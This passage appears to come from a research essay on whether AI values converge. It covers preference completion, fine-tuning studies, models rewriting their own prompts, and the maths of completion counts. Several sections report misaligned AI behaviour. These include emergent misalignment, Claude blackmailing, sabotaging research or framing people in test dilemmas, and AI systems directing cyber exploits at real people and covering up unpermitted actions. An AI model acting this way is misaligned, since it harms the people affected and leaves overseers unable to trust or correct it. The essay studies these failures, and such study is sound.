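| Fashion-MNIST, base | 31.7 / 58.8 / 56.3 | 62.1 / 76.5 / 69.4 | 67.3 / 76.4 / 75.7 |
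| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 32.4 / 53.6 / 49.9 | 61.5 / 72.8 / 67.6 | 65.6 / 71.0 / 72.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 33.4 / 61.2 / 59.0 | 62.0 / 77.5 / 76.9 | 68.1 / 79.6 / 79.8 |

Gradient training's average lead over random sampling falls from 25 percentage points with 30 images to 12 with 300 and 10 with 600. The lead shrinks in all twelve comparisons between 30 and 300 images. It grows again in four of them between 300 and 600, and gradient training is still ahead in all twelve with 600. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the training method's bias matters most when data are scarce, and that the bias of the network's design becomes more important as the amount of data grows.

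The gap may narrow partly just because both methods have less room to improve. On MNIST, random sampling with the base network makes 1.7 times as many errors as full gradient training when both use 30 images, and 2.2 times as many when both use 600. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio falls from 1.7 to 1.4. Gradient training's lead in percentage points clearly shrinks, but it is less clear that random sampling is becoming a good substitute for it.

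The results do show how much depends on what we count. Giving equal weight to every way of labelling the new images would lead us to expect an accuracy of 10 per cent. If we instead weight equally every network that fits 600 training images, accuracy is between 66 and 77 per cent, and training the networks rather than drawing them at random adds only 5 to 14 points. Counting outcomes, as a completion count does, is therefore a far worse guide here than counting networks.

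These networks provide only limited evidence about AI goals. Pakman and colleagues used small networks with restricted weights to isolate a basic effect, and don't present them as models of large-scale training. They also measured accuracy, not agreement between networks. In every case, the accuracies of randomly drawn networks clustered more tightly as the data grew, but two networks that each label 75 per cent of the images correctly could still disagree on up to half of them. Every new image also has a correct label, which the training images help to predict, whereas an unranked pair of options may have no correct order, and the agent's settled comparisons may not help us predict how it will rank them.

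### When several lessons fit the same data

Fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, is closer to the problem of completing a preference. The examples usually fit several lessons, and the model's later behaviour is evidence of which one it learned.

In emergent misalignment, researchers fine-tune a model on a narrow task, such as writing code with security holes, and the model also starts behaving badly on unrelated subjects. The training examples fit both the narrow lesson "write insecure code" and the broad lesson "behave badly". *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports an attempt to avoid the broad lesson by changing the learning schedule, which sets the size of the training steps at each stage. None of the 29 schedules tried on one model and one subject improved behaviour on other subjects while fitting the training examples at least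 as well. This suggests that, at least in that setting, the broad lesson didn't result from the choice of one particular schedule.

It can be hard to tell which lesson a model has learned. Researchers disagree about whether mixing harmless examples into the training data prevents emergent misalignment. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) traces much of this disagreement to how researchers test the models. Using longer test prompts substantially changes how much misbehaviour they measure in the same models.

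In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of teaching good behaviour to Claude Sonnet 4, an AI model made by Anthropic. They tested the model in fictional dilemmas where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Sizes in the table are in tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process.

| Fine-tuning data | Size | Misbehaviour in the tests |
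|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well and reasons about its values | 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma themselves | 3 million | about 1% |

In both 30-million-token sets, the AI resists temptation in every example, but the misbehaviour rates after training differ by a factor of five. The advice examples resemble the tests least, because the user faces the dilemma and the AI only discusses it. Training on them worked as well as training on a set 28 times the size, and the resulting model also did best in a separate automated audit of its behaviour. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Before using it, the researchers had Claude rewrite it to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude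 should act. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19 per cent.

A count of the goals that fit each dataset would not have predicted these differences. Many goals fit ten thousand stories about resisting temptation, whether or not the stories include the reasoning. Including the reasons apparently made the model more likely to learn lessons that apply more widely. Two developers who want the same behaviour and reward the same actions could therefore end up with quite different systems because they wrote their examples differently.

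### How far the lessons carry

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. This cut the rate of blackmail in one test from 65 to 19 per cent. In a related experiment, the benefits of training on constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which developers reward good responses.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a much less encouraging result for a similar method. Training a model on documents about misaligned AI made it behave worse in closely related settings, but the effect tended to disappear after further training in reasoning. The effect also didn't carry over to more realistic tests, where the model scored about the same as one trained on documents about aligned AI. OpenAI describes these results as early. The two companies used different models,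 documents and tests, so either method might work in one setting and fail in another.

Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) gave a more pessimistic view from inside Anthropic. Lindsey wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The update also noted that Claude and other AI systems have directed cyber exploits at real people and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Kutasov and colleagues' results are compatible with this view. They found that training on dilemmas close to the test improved the test score without improving the results of the separate audit, and they acknowledge that their tests cover a limited set of failures.

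*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides more favourable evidence. In the study, AI agents searched for training methods that reduce ten known problems, such as deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't optimised for, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But each check tested for the same kind of failure the method was meant to fix. It may be easier to make a model less deceptive across many tests than to give it a character that holds in every context.

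How far alignment training generalises determines which comparisons in a system's completion a developer can influence. If the training reaches only situations like its examples, it will leave many comparisons to earlier training. Kutasov and colleagues think something like this happened when Claude resorted to blackmail. In their account, its safety training had consisted mostly of ordinary chats, so in an unfamiliar situation the model fell back on what it had learned from general text, including science fiction about AIs. Different developers train on much of the same text, so poor generalisation could make their systems more alike on the questions that none of them addressed.

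### Preferences measured across models

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) found signs of such a convergence. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of them. They presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers into a probability that the model prefers one outcome to the other.

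The researchers then fitted a statistical model in which the utility of each outcome x varies around an average μ(x) with variance σ²(x). The probability of choosing x over y is Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 1/2, the language model should choose the outcome with the higher average 84 per cent of the time. The formula predicted choices that the researchers had left out of the fit more accurately for more capable language models.

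More capable models also had fewer cycles in their preferences. If a model answered by coin toss, any three outcomes would form a cycle a quarter of the time. For the largest models, this happened less than 1 per cent of the time. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest measured utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

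The utilities of different models also became more similar as the models became more capable. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that overlapping training data are responsible, but they didn't test this by varying the data. Similar post-training could have the same effect.

Similar utilities are compatible with a very low chance of exact agreement. There are 124,750 pairs among 500 outcomes. If the utilities of two models follow bell curves with a correlation of r, they put a share of arccos(r)/π of the pairs in opposite order:

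| Correlation between two models' utilities | Pairs in opposite order | Share of all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62,375 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 41,583 | 33% |
| 0.9 | about 17,900 | 14% |
| 0.99 | about 5,600 | 4.5% |

Even at a correlation of 0.99, the two rankings are almost certain to differ, so the agreement probability would be close to zero. The ranking distance is more useful here because it can fall a long way even while every model still has a different ranking.

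*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) shows how different models complete the same partial order. Buchanan and Foster asked twelve models from six developers to choose between investment portfolios, each with an expected return and a standard deviation, which measures risk. The 170 portfolios combined 17 levels of return with 10 levels of risk. Anyone who likes return and dislikes risk will prefer a portfolio that is better in one respect and no worse in the other. This gives a partial order that leaves open how much extra return makes up for extra risk. It has about 3 × 10¹²³ completions.

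All twelve models respected the settled comparisons. Buchanan and Foster then described each model's other choices with the formula μ − β(σ² + μ²), where μ is the expected return, σ the standard deviation and β the risk aversion. As β rises, any two portfolios change order at most once, so the formula can produce at most 14,366 rankings of the 170 portfolios. For the seven models with public weights, it explained between 89 and 98 per cent of the variation in how strongly the model favoured one option. The models' rankings may not follow the formula exactly, but they are close to a very small set of completions.

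Within that family, all the models were averse to risk, but β ranged from 0.0031 for one of Alibaba's Qwen models to 0.0114 for one of Mistral's. At these values, the Qwen model would choose a portfolio with a 10 per cent return and a standard deviation of 30 over one with a 5 per cent return and a standard deviation of 10, while the Mistral model would make the opposite choice. The developer's name is a poor guide to β, since two of Meta's models had values of 0.009 and 0.005. Buchanan and Foster could also use fine-tuning to bring β close to a chosen target. A developer who cares about this trade-off can therefore select the completion, at least for choices like these.

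Both studies compared finished models that differ in size, data and training method, so they can't isolate the effect of the random seed. Mingard and colleagues' small networks settled on many different functions when only their starting weights changed, but those networks had no preferences to compare. A direct test would train the same language model several times, changing only the seed, and ask each resulting model the same questions. Repeating all of a large model's training takes a lot of compute, but repeating only the fine-tuning need not. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, one attempt took about 30 minutes on a single graphics processor.

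### Slightly better options

The low rate of cycles in Mazeika and colleagues' study suggests that the largest models already have something close to a full ranking. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) challenged this in *Incoherent Values?* with a version of Hare's sweetening test. They took outcomes from the same collection and wrote a ladder of seven versions of each, from worst to best, by changing one relevant property. After checking the order, they kept 100 ladders. They asked models to compare every version with 30 unrelated outcomes, repeating each question 20 times and swapping the options half the time.

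If a model ranks its options consistently, a better version of an outcome should win at least as often as a worse one against the same rival. Ajayi and colleagues counted a ladder of versions as consistent against a given rival only if the win rate did not fall at any of the six steps. Ladders met this test 59.5 per cent of the time on average across 16 model configurations, with a range from 10.1 to 80.1 per cent. When the models compared two versions of the same outcome directly, they chose the better one 97.3 per cent of the time. The models could therefore usually tell which version was better, but their choices between a version and a rival often did not reflect this.

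The pass mark is strict. If each step had a 92 per cent chance of going the right way, independently of the others, a ladder would pass about 60 per cent of the time. A model could also pass by not responding to the improvements, because its win rate would stay flat and so never fall. This may have helped Claude Opus 4.6, which had the highest score but whose average win rate hardly changed from the worst version to the best.

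Larger models weren't reliably more consistent. With reasoning switched off, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 passed 41.3 per cent of the time, the smaller Mini 54.1 per cent and the smallest, Nano, 25.3 per cent. Reasoning before answering raised these scores to 58.6, 74.3 and 58.2 per cent. Results also varied by subject. Models that reasoned averaged 89 per cent on questions about life and species but 39 per cent on personal freedom, although each of those subjects had only three or four ladders.

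The two studies may both be right. Three outcomes picked at random from 500 will often differ greatly in value, so a model with only a rough ranking will seldom produce a cycle. The ladders test small differences, where a rough ranking is least reliable. The failures could also reflect gaps in the model's preferences rather than contradictions. Suppose a model chooses A over B but B over A+. If these choices express preferences, they form a cycle with its preference for A+ over A. If the model has no preference between B and either version of A, it may have picked arbitrarily each time, and its preferences are incomplete but contain no cycle.

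Ajayi and colleagues point out that the models usually answered decisively, with win rates close to 0 or 1. But they had set the models to answer with as little randomness as possible, so asking the same question ten times in the same words would mostly produce the same answer, whether or not it reflected a preference.

### An uncertain starting point

A completion count depends on whether we read these answers as preferences or as arbitrary picks, because the count is for a particular starting preference. If we can't tell which comparisons a model has settled, we don't know which completions to count.

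The problem is worse because models' answers also depend on how a question is worded and presented. Buchanan and Foster offered models two identical portfolios and found that many strongly favoured one position on the list. Adding a plainly worse third option also changed how strongly the models favoured one of the original two. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude misbehaved more often in a fictional dilemma when the AI in the story had a different name. Their models also answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think.

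One response is to treat a comparison as settled only if the model gives the same answer under every wording. Suppose a model ranks ten options completely, so that its preference has one completion. When asked again in different words, it reverses the top two options, the next two, and so on down the list. Keeping only the comparisons that both rankings share leaves five pairs open and allows 2⁵, or 32, completions. Further wordings can raise this number but never lower it. A large count might therefore mean that the model has many open preferences, or that someone tested it with many wordings.

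Mazeika and colleagues averaged the answers over both orders of the options, which keeps the list short but hides the reason for an even result. A model would appear indifferent if it always picked the first option or valued both equally, and it might also appear indifferent if it couldn't compare them.

We can instead give a probability to each possible starting preference, and then to the completions of each. In the A+ example, suppose we are sure that the model prefers A+ to A, but there is only an even chance that it also prefers A to B. If it does, the only completion is A+ ≻ A ≻ B. If it doesn't, there are three possible completions, including that one. If we weight those three equally, the probability of A+ ≻ A ≻ B is 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/3, or 2/3, and the other two have 1/6 each. The effective number of completions is 2.4, not 3. The completions aren't equally likely overall, even though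 we weighted them equally for each starting preference, because a completion shared by several starting preferences gets probability from each.

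## What happens when language models rewrite their own values?

A language model's system prompt is the standing instructions it reads before each conversation. A model that can edit its own prompt can restate its values, test the result and revise again, and researchers can record each revision. Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, set up this loop 54 times with six models from four companies.

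Every run began with an empty prompt. In each round, the model drafted a new version of the prompt, tried it out in conversations with a copy of itself, and either adopted it or declared convergence, meaning it saw no further change worth making. Stroganov used three sets of instructions. In freedom mode the model had no goal, in happiness mode it had to make itself happier, and in improvement mode it had to make itself better by its own definition. Each model went through each mode three times, normally with a limit of 20 versions.

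| Model | Stopped: freedom | Stopped: happiness | Stopped: improvement | Stopped: all runs | Average versions adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 9 of 9 | 2.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 9 of 9 | 3.0 |
| Grok-4 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 6 of 9 | 12.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 4 of 9 | 13.7 |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 9 | 17.7 |
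| GPT-4o | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 9 | 18.0 |

Both Claude models declared convergence in every run, usually within three versions. GPT-4o did so in only 11 per cent of its runs. Stroganov let one GPT-4o run continue to 101 versions, and it still hadn't stopped. A system with a 5 per cent chance of stopping in each round would run that long less than 1 per cent of the time, but it would outlast a 20-round limit 36 per cent of the time. So some of the other 22 unfinished runs might have stopped if Stroganov had let them run longer, as one Grok run did at version 20.

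### A run that went in circles

In one of its happiness runs, Gemini kept replacing one persona with another. It called itself the Weaver, the Gardener and the Resonator at versions 10, 11 and 12, and again in the same order at versions 14 to 16. The Weaver found joy in tying threads together. The Gardener of version 15 objected that a tapestry is dead and doesn't grow, and the Resonator in turn found the Gardener's duties a burden. The Weaver and the Gardener came back at versions 19 and 20.

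If each replacement expresses a preference for the new persona over the old one, this looks like a cyclic preference that the system keeps acting on and never corrects. A less interesting explanation is that the model was following instructions to produce a happier version each time, and did so by finding fault with the current one. Either way, the run has no final ranking. The persona an observer finds depends on when they stop the run, since version 14 is a Weaver and one round later it is a Gardener.

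In its unfinished runs, GPT-4o kept replacing words such as "Enhanced" and "Adaptive" with "Unbounded" and "Dynamic" without changing the prompt's structure. Stroganov took 20 revisions it made in improvement mode, generated answers with the prompts from before and after each one, and had GPT-4o judge the answers without knowing which was which. In all 20 cases, its verdict changed when the order of the answers was reversed, so it had no stable preference for either version. Its behaviour may therefore have hardly changed, even though the wording kept changing. Similarly, a model that declares convergence has decided to stop editing, but this doesn't show that it has resolved its conflicts.

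### Shared values and modest clustering

Three values, clarity, curiosity and honesty, each appeared in at least five of the nine runs of every model and were present from the first version onwards. Helpfulness narrowly missed this threshold because it appeared in only four of GPT-4o's runs. No model included deception or power-seeking among its values.

To compare the final prompts, Stroganov checked each one for 14 families of value words. The honesty family, for example, includes "honest", "truth" and "sincere". The overlap between two prompts, known as the Jaccard index, is the number of families they share divided by the number found in either. If one prompt mentions honesty, care and curiosity, and another mentions honesty, curiosity, clarity and growth, they share two of five families, so their overlap is 0.4.

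The average overlap was 0.59 for two prompts by the same model and 0.48 for two prompts by different models. To test whether chance could produce this gap, Stroganov ran a permutation test, shuffling the model names among the 54 prompts 5,000 times. After shuffling, prompts with the same name had an average overlap of 0.49. The real average of 0.59 was about twelve standard deviations higher, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The modes can't explain the gap either, because only a quarter of the same-model pairs come from the same mode, compared with a third of the different-model pairs.

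Prompt length might explain some of the overlap between runs, because longer prompts mention more families. Two prompts that each mention 12 of the 14 families, picked at random, have an average overlap of 0.75. If each mentions only three, the average is 0.14. GPT-5.1, which wrote by far the longest prompts, had the highest overlap between its own runs, at 0.77. Claude Sonnet had the lowest, at 0.28. One of Sonnet's runs ended with a prompt of eight words: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." Sonnet stopped every time and GPT-5.1 less than half the time, so a model that reliably stops doesn't necessarily end with similar prompts across runs.

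The models also differed before any revision. Stroganov asked five of them about their values outside the loop, and each model's final prompts overlapped more with its own answers than with the other models' answers, by 0.03 to 0.17. Revision seems to have preserved differences that training had already produced, though these margins are small and prompt length could also affect them.

In 22 of the 54 runs, a model dropped the words for at least one of four core values (honesty, helpfulness, safety and uncertainty) that an earlier version of its prompt had included. This is weak evidence for Armstrong's suggestion that a value lost during reflection is unlikely to return, because GPT-4o and Gemini kept adding and removing value words at a steady rate, which suggests that some of the lost words came back. A model may also keep a value after dropping the word for it. Sonnet cut its prompt to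 eight words, saying that it didn't need instructions for carrying out its values, and found no loss of ability in its own tests.

### What the final prompts leave open

Stroganov's results suggest a shared core of values, modest clustering by model, and some runs that don't settle within the time allowed. A count of coherent completions leaves out the runs that don't settle.

Most of the runs that stopped may not have ended with a full ranking either. A prompt that lists honesty, clarity and curiosity is compatible with six strict rankings, and the model may rank the values differently in different situations. The phrase "truth over performance" does settle a comparison, but it is an exception, and it comes from a prompt of three short phrases. Two models with identical lists could still disagree about every trade-off, so the overlap between their value words can't be converted into a probability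 of agreement or a distance between rankings.

The models started from an empty prompt, but training had already shaped their preferences, and Stroganov didn't measure which comparisons it had settled. We therefore have no known starting preference whose completions we could count. The six models were also trained similarly, which could explain their shared core regardless of what revision does.

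Finally, the models edited only their prompts, and their weights stayed fixed. *Value Dynamics* describes a loop that changes the weights. The experimenter trained a value into a model, then repeatedly had a judge choose which of the model's answers to train it on next. Two measurements from the first round predicted where the value would end up: how much the candidate answers varied, and how closely the judge's choices tracked the value. If this holds more widely, the direction of revision may be predictable long before the revision finishes. But an outside judge drove the changes, so the loop is closer to training than to reflection.

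### Revising a written identity

Two other experiments started from a known description of the agents' values. In *MicroVerse*, Ng, Joshi and colleagues (2026) put 25 agents, all running on Claude Haiku 4.5, in a simulated desert where they had to find water to survive. Each agent had a written profile of its values and moral limits, which it could revise after enough important events. Only eight of the 75 agent histories they studied included a revision, partly because many agents died and others never reached the point of reflecting. Agents with ruthless profiles added a few limits that protected others, but Ng and colleagues can't tell whether the setting, the instructions or the model's earlier training caused this. They plan to test whether a sudden shock removes limits that survive gradual pressure, which would be direct evidence that an agent's final values depend on the path it took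 to reach them.

Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, tested whether restoring an agent's original description also restores its behaviour. Tallam replaced a description that called for caution with one that called for quick, decisive answers, let the agent build up memories, and then put the original back. On a scale of how strongly the answers showed the decisive style, the agent scored 2.0 before the change, 7.0 after it, and 5.4 after the original description was restored, so about two-thirds of the shift remained.

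This was a small test with five tasks, judged by another AI model. The result is also less surprising than it sounds, because the agent still had its memories of users who had asked for speed. But it means that two agents with the same written values can behave differently because of what happened to them earlier.

### Values among interacting agents

Other agents could also shift a system's values. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (Atif, Saha and Choudhury, 2026) simulated about 1,200 people, with values based on answers to the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs. The values were measured on two scales, one running from traditional to secular and the other from survival, which stresses security, to self-expression. Each agent held about six conversations on subjects such as retirement ages and farmers' water use, and kept a memory of how each conversation had affected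 its values.

The table uses the strict standard, which requires an agent to lean clearly towards its assigned values. The last two columns show the share of agents with each profile at the end.

| Model | Expressed assigned values at the start | Drifted later | Moderate on both scales (19.8% as assigned) | Traditional and survival (10.3% as assigned) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.2% | 1.9% | 13.0% | 18.4% |
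| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 44.6% | 3.9% | 7.7% | 37.2% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 32.1% | 6.4% | 6.6% | 39.2% |

Most of the agents' apparent convergence on tradition and security came at the outset, when the models failed to adopt the profiles they had been given. Few agents' values differed much between their first two conversations and their history as a whole. An experimenter who compared only the assigned and final values would have mistaken the initial failure for consolidation.

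The low drift figures call for some caution because the whole history includes the first two conversations, which makes later change harder to see, and because six conversations is a short history. Some rare combinations of values also became more common, so the agents didn't all move to one profile. The study is weaker evidence about consolidation than Stroganov's because the agents were playing assigned characters and nobody asked them to resolve conflicts in their values.

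Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. They converted each reply into a list of numbers representing its content and style, and tracked how these changed over the debate. When a model debated a copy of itself, its replies drifted towards a region typical of that model. When they repeated selected debates with three random seeds, the replies ended in similar regions. When different models debated, they changed the paths of each other's replies, some much more strongly than others. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that the endpoints of dialogues cluster by model, with some overlap.

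One of Ko and Geiping's measures is less informative than it appears. They divide the average squared distance between a model's endpoints and its nearest neighbour's by the spread of the model's own endpoints, and treat a score above one as a sign of separation. But that average always includes the model's own spread, so the score exceeds one whatever the data. Two models with identical sets of endpoints would score two, and four of the eight models in the table scored lower. The plots and repeated runs are better evidence, but they show how models talk, which may have little to do with how the models would rank their options.

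### A direct test

None of these experiments compares the spread of final rankings with a completion count. The following design would.

To measure a model's starting preference, researchers would ask it to compare every pair among, say, six options, repeating each question with different wordings and with the options in both orders. They should keep the setting fixed, for instance by always presenting the model as a medical assistant. In tests on one Llama model, *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that changing the setting significantly moved 36 per cent of the ranks it examined, whereas rewording the question moved 9 per cent. Slightly improving some options would then help separate gaps from ties.

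Suppose the model has ranked three jobs against each other and three cities against each other, but has no settled view on how any job compares with any city. That leaves nine pairs open and 20 ways to complete the ranking. The researchers should also be able to find starting preferences that contain cycles. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found more cycles than random variation in the answers could explain, in every combination of model and dataset it tested. In *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), only 36 of 60 sets of moral judgments fitted a ranking. If the starting preferences contain a cycle, the researchers would have to decide before the test which ways of repairing it to count.

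An experiment could vary the order of the conflicts. The model would take up the open pairs one at a time and keep a written record of its decisions, which it could revise. Ten random orders with 20 runs each would give 200 runs. *Clarification Is Not Correction* (2026) gives some reason to expect the order to matter. It found that models did worse on tasks when an ambiguous version came before the clarification, even though they ended up with equivalent information.

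The order of the two options within each question needs to be randomised separately. *When Specifications Conflict* (2026) found that option order had the largest effect when a model otherwise had little preference between the alternatives, as is likely with open pairs. Without this randomisation, a habit of choosing the second option could be mistaken for a settled value.

The model may fail to consolidate its values, so it should be free to leave a pair unranked. *incoherent ai identities can also be stable* reports that models don't always want to give up an incoherent identity, so forcing an answer could create a ranking the model doesn't have. The researchers would separately record runs that end with gaps or in a cycle, or that reverse a comparison from the starting preference. Only the remaining runs have reached one of the 20 completions.

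To measure the result, researchers would start new conversations with the model, give it the final record without the discussion that led to it, and ask it to compare all the pairs again. They would also give it tasks in which the options conflict, to check whether its behaviour fits its stated ranking. A control group would answer the same questions twice with no revision in between, because some answers will change anyway.

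**Comparing the spread with the count.** If all 200 runs reach a completion, they form 19,900 pairs. In 1,900 of those pairs, both runs addressed the conflicts in the same order. If these pairs agree much more often than the other 18,000, the revision path affects which completion a run reaches. Shuffling the order labels would test whether the difference could be chance.

The effective number should be compared with a benchmark that accounts for sample size, since a limited sample misses some outcomes. With 20 equally likely completions, 200 runs would give an estimate of about 19 on average. Stroganov had nine runs for each model, so the estimate could not exceed nine. A system that filled the ranks from the best down by tossing coins would have a true effective number of about 17, so an estimate of 17 would be little evidence that the model had reasons for its choices. An estimate of three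 would be hard to explain by either coin tosses or equal weights.

Researchers could repeat the experiment across models, but different models will rarely start with the same gaps. They could write the same starting comparisons into every prompt, but Atif and colleagues' results suggest that many models would not adopt them, so researchers would need to measure each model's preferences again before revision begins. Fine-tuning one model several times with different seeds would produce copies with more similar starting gaps. Researchers could then train each copy on the choices it made during revision and repeat the measurements without the written record, to test whether the new ranking had become part of the copy's weights.

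## When does a completion count say something about convergence or divergence?

The model in the experiment proposed above had ranked three jobs and three cities separately, which left nine open pairs and 20 completions. If such a model fills every gap and keeps every judgment it started with, we can set limits on the result without knowing how it chooses. The effective number of outcomes can't exceed 20. Two independent runs must reach the same completion at least 5 per cent of the time, and on average they can disagree on at most 4.5 of the 15 pairs.

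All three limits set a maximum on the spread but no minimum. A small count can therefore guarantee convergence, but a large count only makes divergence possible.

### What a small count guarantees

The effective number can't exceed the count, N, because the average of a logarithm is never more than the logarithm of the average. Entropy is the average of log₂(1/p), where p is the probability of the completion the system reaches, so it is at most the logarithm of the average of 1/p. That average is the sum of p × 1/p over all the completions that have any chance of occurring, which is the number of those completions and so at most N. Entropy is therefore at most log₂ N bits, which corresponds to an effective number of N. The same rule, applied to p, shows that the agreement probability is at least one divided by the effective number, and so at least 1/N.

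Ecologists use the same quantities to describe a forest. They can count its species, calculate the effective number of species, or divide one by the chance that two randomly chosen trees belong to the same species. All three are Hill numbers, which *An information-geometric framework for mapping maximum potential biodiversity* (2026) defines with a single formula. Tom Leinster's *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) notes that the species count is the most common measure, although it treats rare and common species alike. A forest with 991 oaks and nine other trees, each of a different species, has ten species but an effective number of 1.07.

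We can bound the average distance by considering each unranked pair separately. If a system ranks one option above the other with probability q, two independent systems disagree about the pair with probability 2q(1 − q), which is at most 1/2. The average distance therefore can't exceed half the number of unranked pairs, whatever the weights.

The number of completions, N, also limits how many pairs can be unranked. We can turn any completion into any other by swapping neighbouring options one pair at a time, and every ordering along the way is also a completion. N − 1 of these swaps are enough to connect all the completions. Each unranked pair must be swapped at least once, because otherwise all the completions would put that pair in the same order. So at most N − 1 pairs are unranked, and the average distance is at most (N − 1)/2. For a preference with three completions, two systems will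 differ on no more than one pair on average.

### Rankings outside the list

These limits fail if the system can reach a ranking that isn't one of the completions. A system that has already ranked ten options has a completion count of one, but if it might reverse up to three of its 45 pairwise judgments, it could reach 209 rankings. Even if the system keeps its ranking 90 per cent of the time, the effective number of rankings can be as high as 6.3 if it could otherwise end up with any of the other 3.6 million.

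People often give up judgments when someone points out a conflict. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, asked participants which rules of rational choice, such as transitivity, they wanted to follow, and then had them choose between lotteries. When a choice broke a rule the participant had selected, the participant could change the choice, drop the rule, do both or leave the conflict alone. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the laboratory data. Participants changed their choice to fit the rule in 218 of 468 conflicts and dropped the rule in 59. They did not resolve the other 191 in either of these ways.

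Nielsen and Rehbeck had also offered participants reversed versions of the rules, to check that they weren't just going along with whatever they had ticked. Participants were more willing to change their choices for the real rules than for the reversed ones, but Bayle and colleagues found clear evidence of this for only two of the six rules, including transitivity, which forbids cycles. An AI system might keep more or fewer of its earlier judgments than these people did when choosing lotteries, but a forecast that assumes it keeps all of them needs some evidence for that assumption.

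When preferences are cyclic, the completion count can be too low even if the agent gives up no more preferences than it has to. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to both C and D, and both C and D to A, and hasn't compared C with D. *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences* proposes counting the rankings that require the fewest changes. Here those are B C D A and B D C A, which drop only the preference for A over B. But if the agent is surest of that preference, it will keep it and drop one other preference from each of the two cycles. This allows six more rankings, for a total of eight.

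Minimal repairs can also break up groups of options, sometimes just pairs, that the agent had already ranked consistently. *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences* examined 1,580 starting preferences over seven options, which had an average of 36 nearest rankings each. For 31 per cent of the starting preferences, at least one of the nearest rankings broke up such a group.

New options also raise the count. If the system with ten ranked options gets an eleventh that it hasn't compared with the others, its count goes from 1 to 11. A twelfth uncompared option raises it to 132. The original limit still applies to the first ten options, so a forecast about those alone can still be correct.

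A change of concepts is harder to handle because it can remove the options that the old judgments were about. Suppose a system prefers bowling to a picnic and a picnic to the cinema, which allows one completion. It then learns to distinguish picnics in the park from picnics on the beach. If both kinds inherit the old judgments, there are two completions. If the system decides that its old judgments were about some typical picnic and apply to neither kind, only its preference for bowling over the cinema remains, and there are 12 completions.

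### How much unequal weighting a count survives

Suppose 99 per cent of the completions share some feature, such as putting X above Y. If all completions are equally likely, the system has a 99 per cent chance of reaching one with that feature. If they are not equally likely, we can still put a lower bound on that chance if we know that no completion is more than r times as likely as any other.

Let s be the share of the N completions that have the feature. In the worst case, each of these has some weight w and each of the rest has a weight of rw. The completions with the feature then have a total weight of sNw, and the rest have a total of r(1 − s)Nw. Dividing the first total by the sum of both shows that the system reaches a completion with the feature with a probability of at least

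s / (s + r(1 − s)).

| Share of completions with the feature | r = 1 | r = 10 | r = 100 | r = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| 99% | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| 99.9% | 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| 99.9999% | 0.999999 | 0.99999 | 0.9999 | 0.999 |

A share of 99 per cent guarantees a majority of the probability only if r is below 99. If completions are weighted by description length, each bit of difference doubles the ratio, so a difference of seven bits can overturn that majority. For a share of 99.9999 per cent, it takes a difference of about 20 bits.

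For example, the earlier agent with five jobs and five cities has 252 completions, and 250 of them mix the two lists at least partly. But if each of the two unmixed rankings were a thousand times as likely as each mixed one, the agent would end up with a mixed ranking only 11 per cent of the time.

We can use average weights instead of a limit on every completion, which may be unreasonable to ask for because a few are bound to be extremely unlikely. If r is the average weight of the completions without the feature divided by the average weight of those with it, the formula gives the exact probability. A forecaster has to judge how strongly the revision process favours one group over the other, but can ignore variation within each group.

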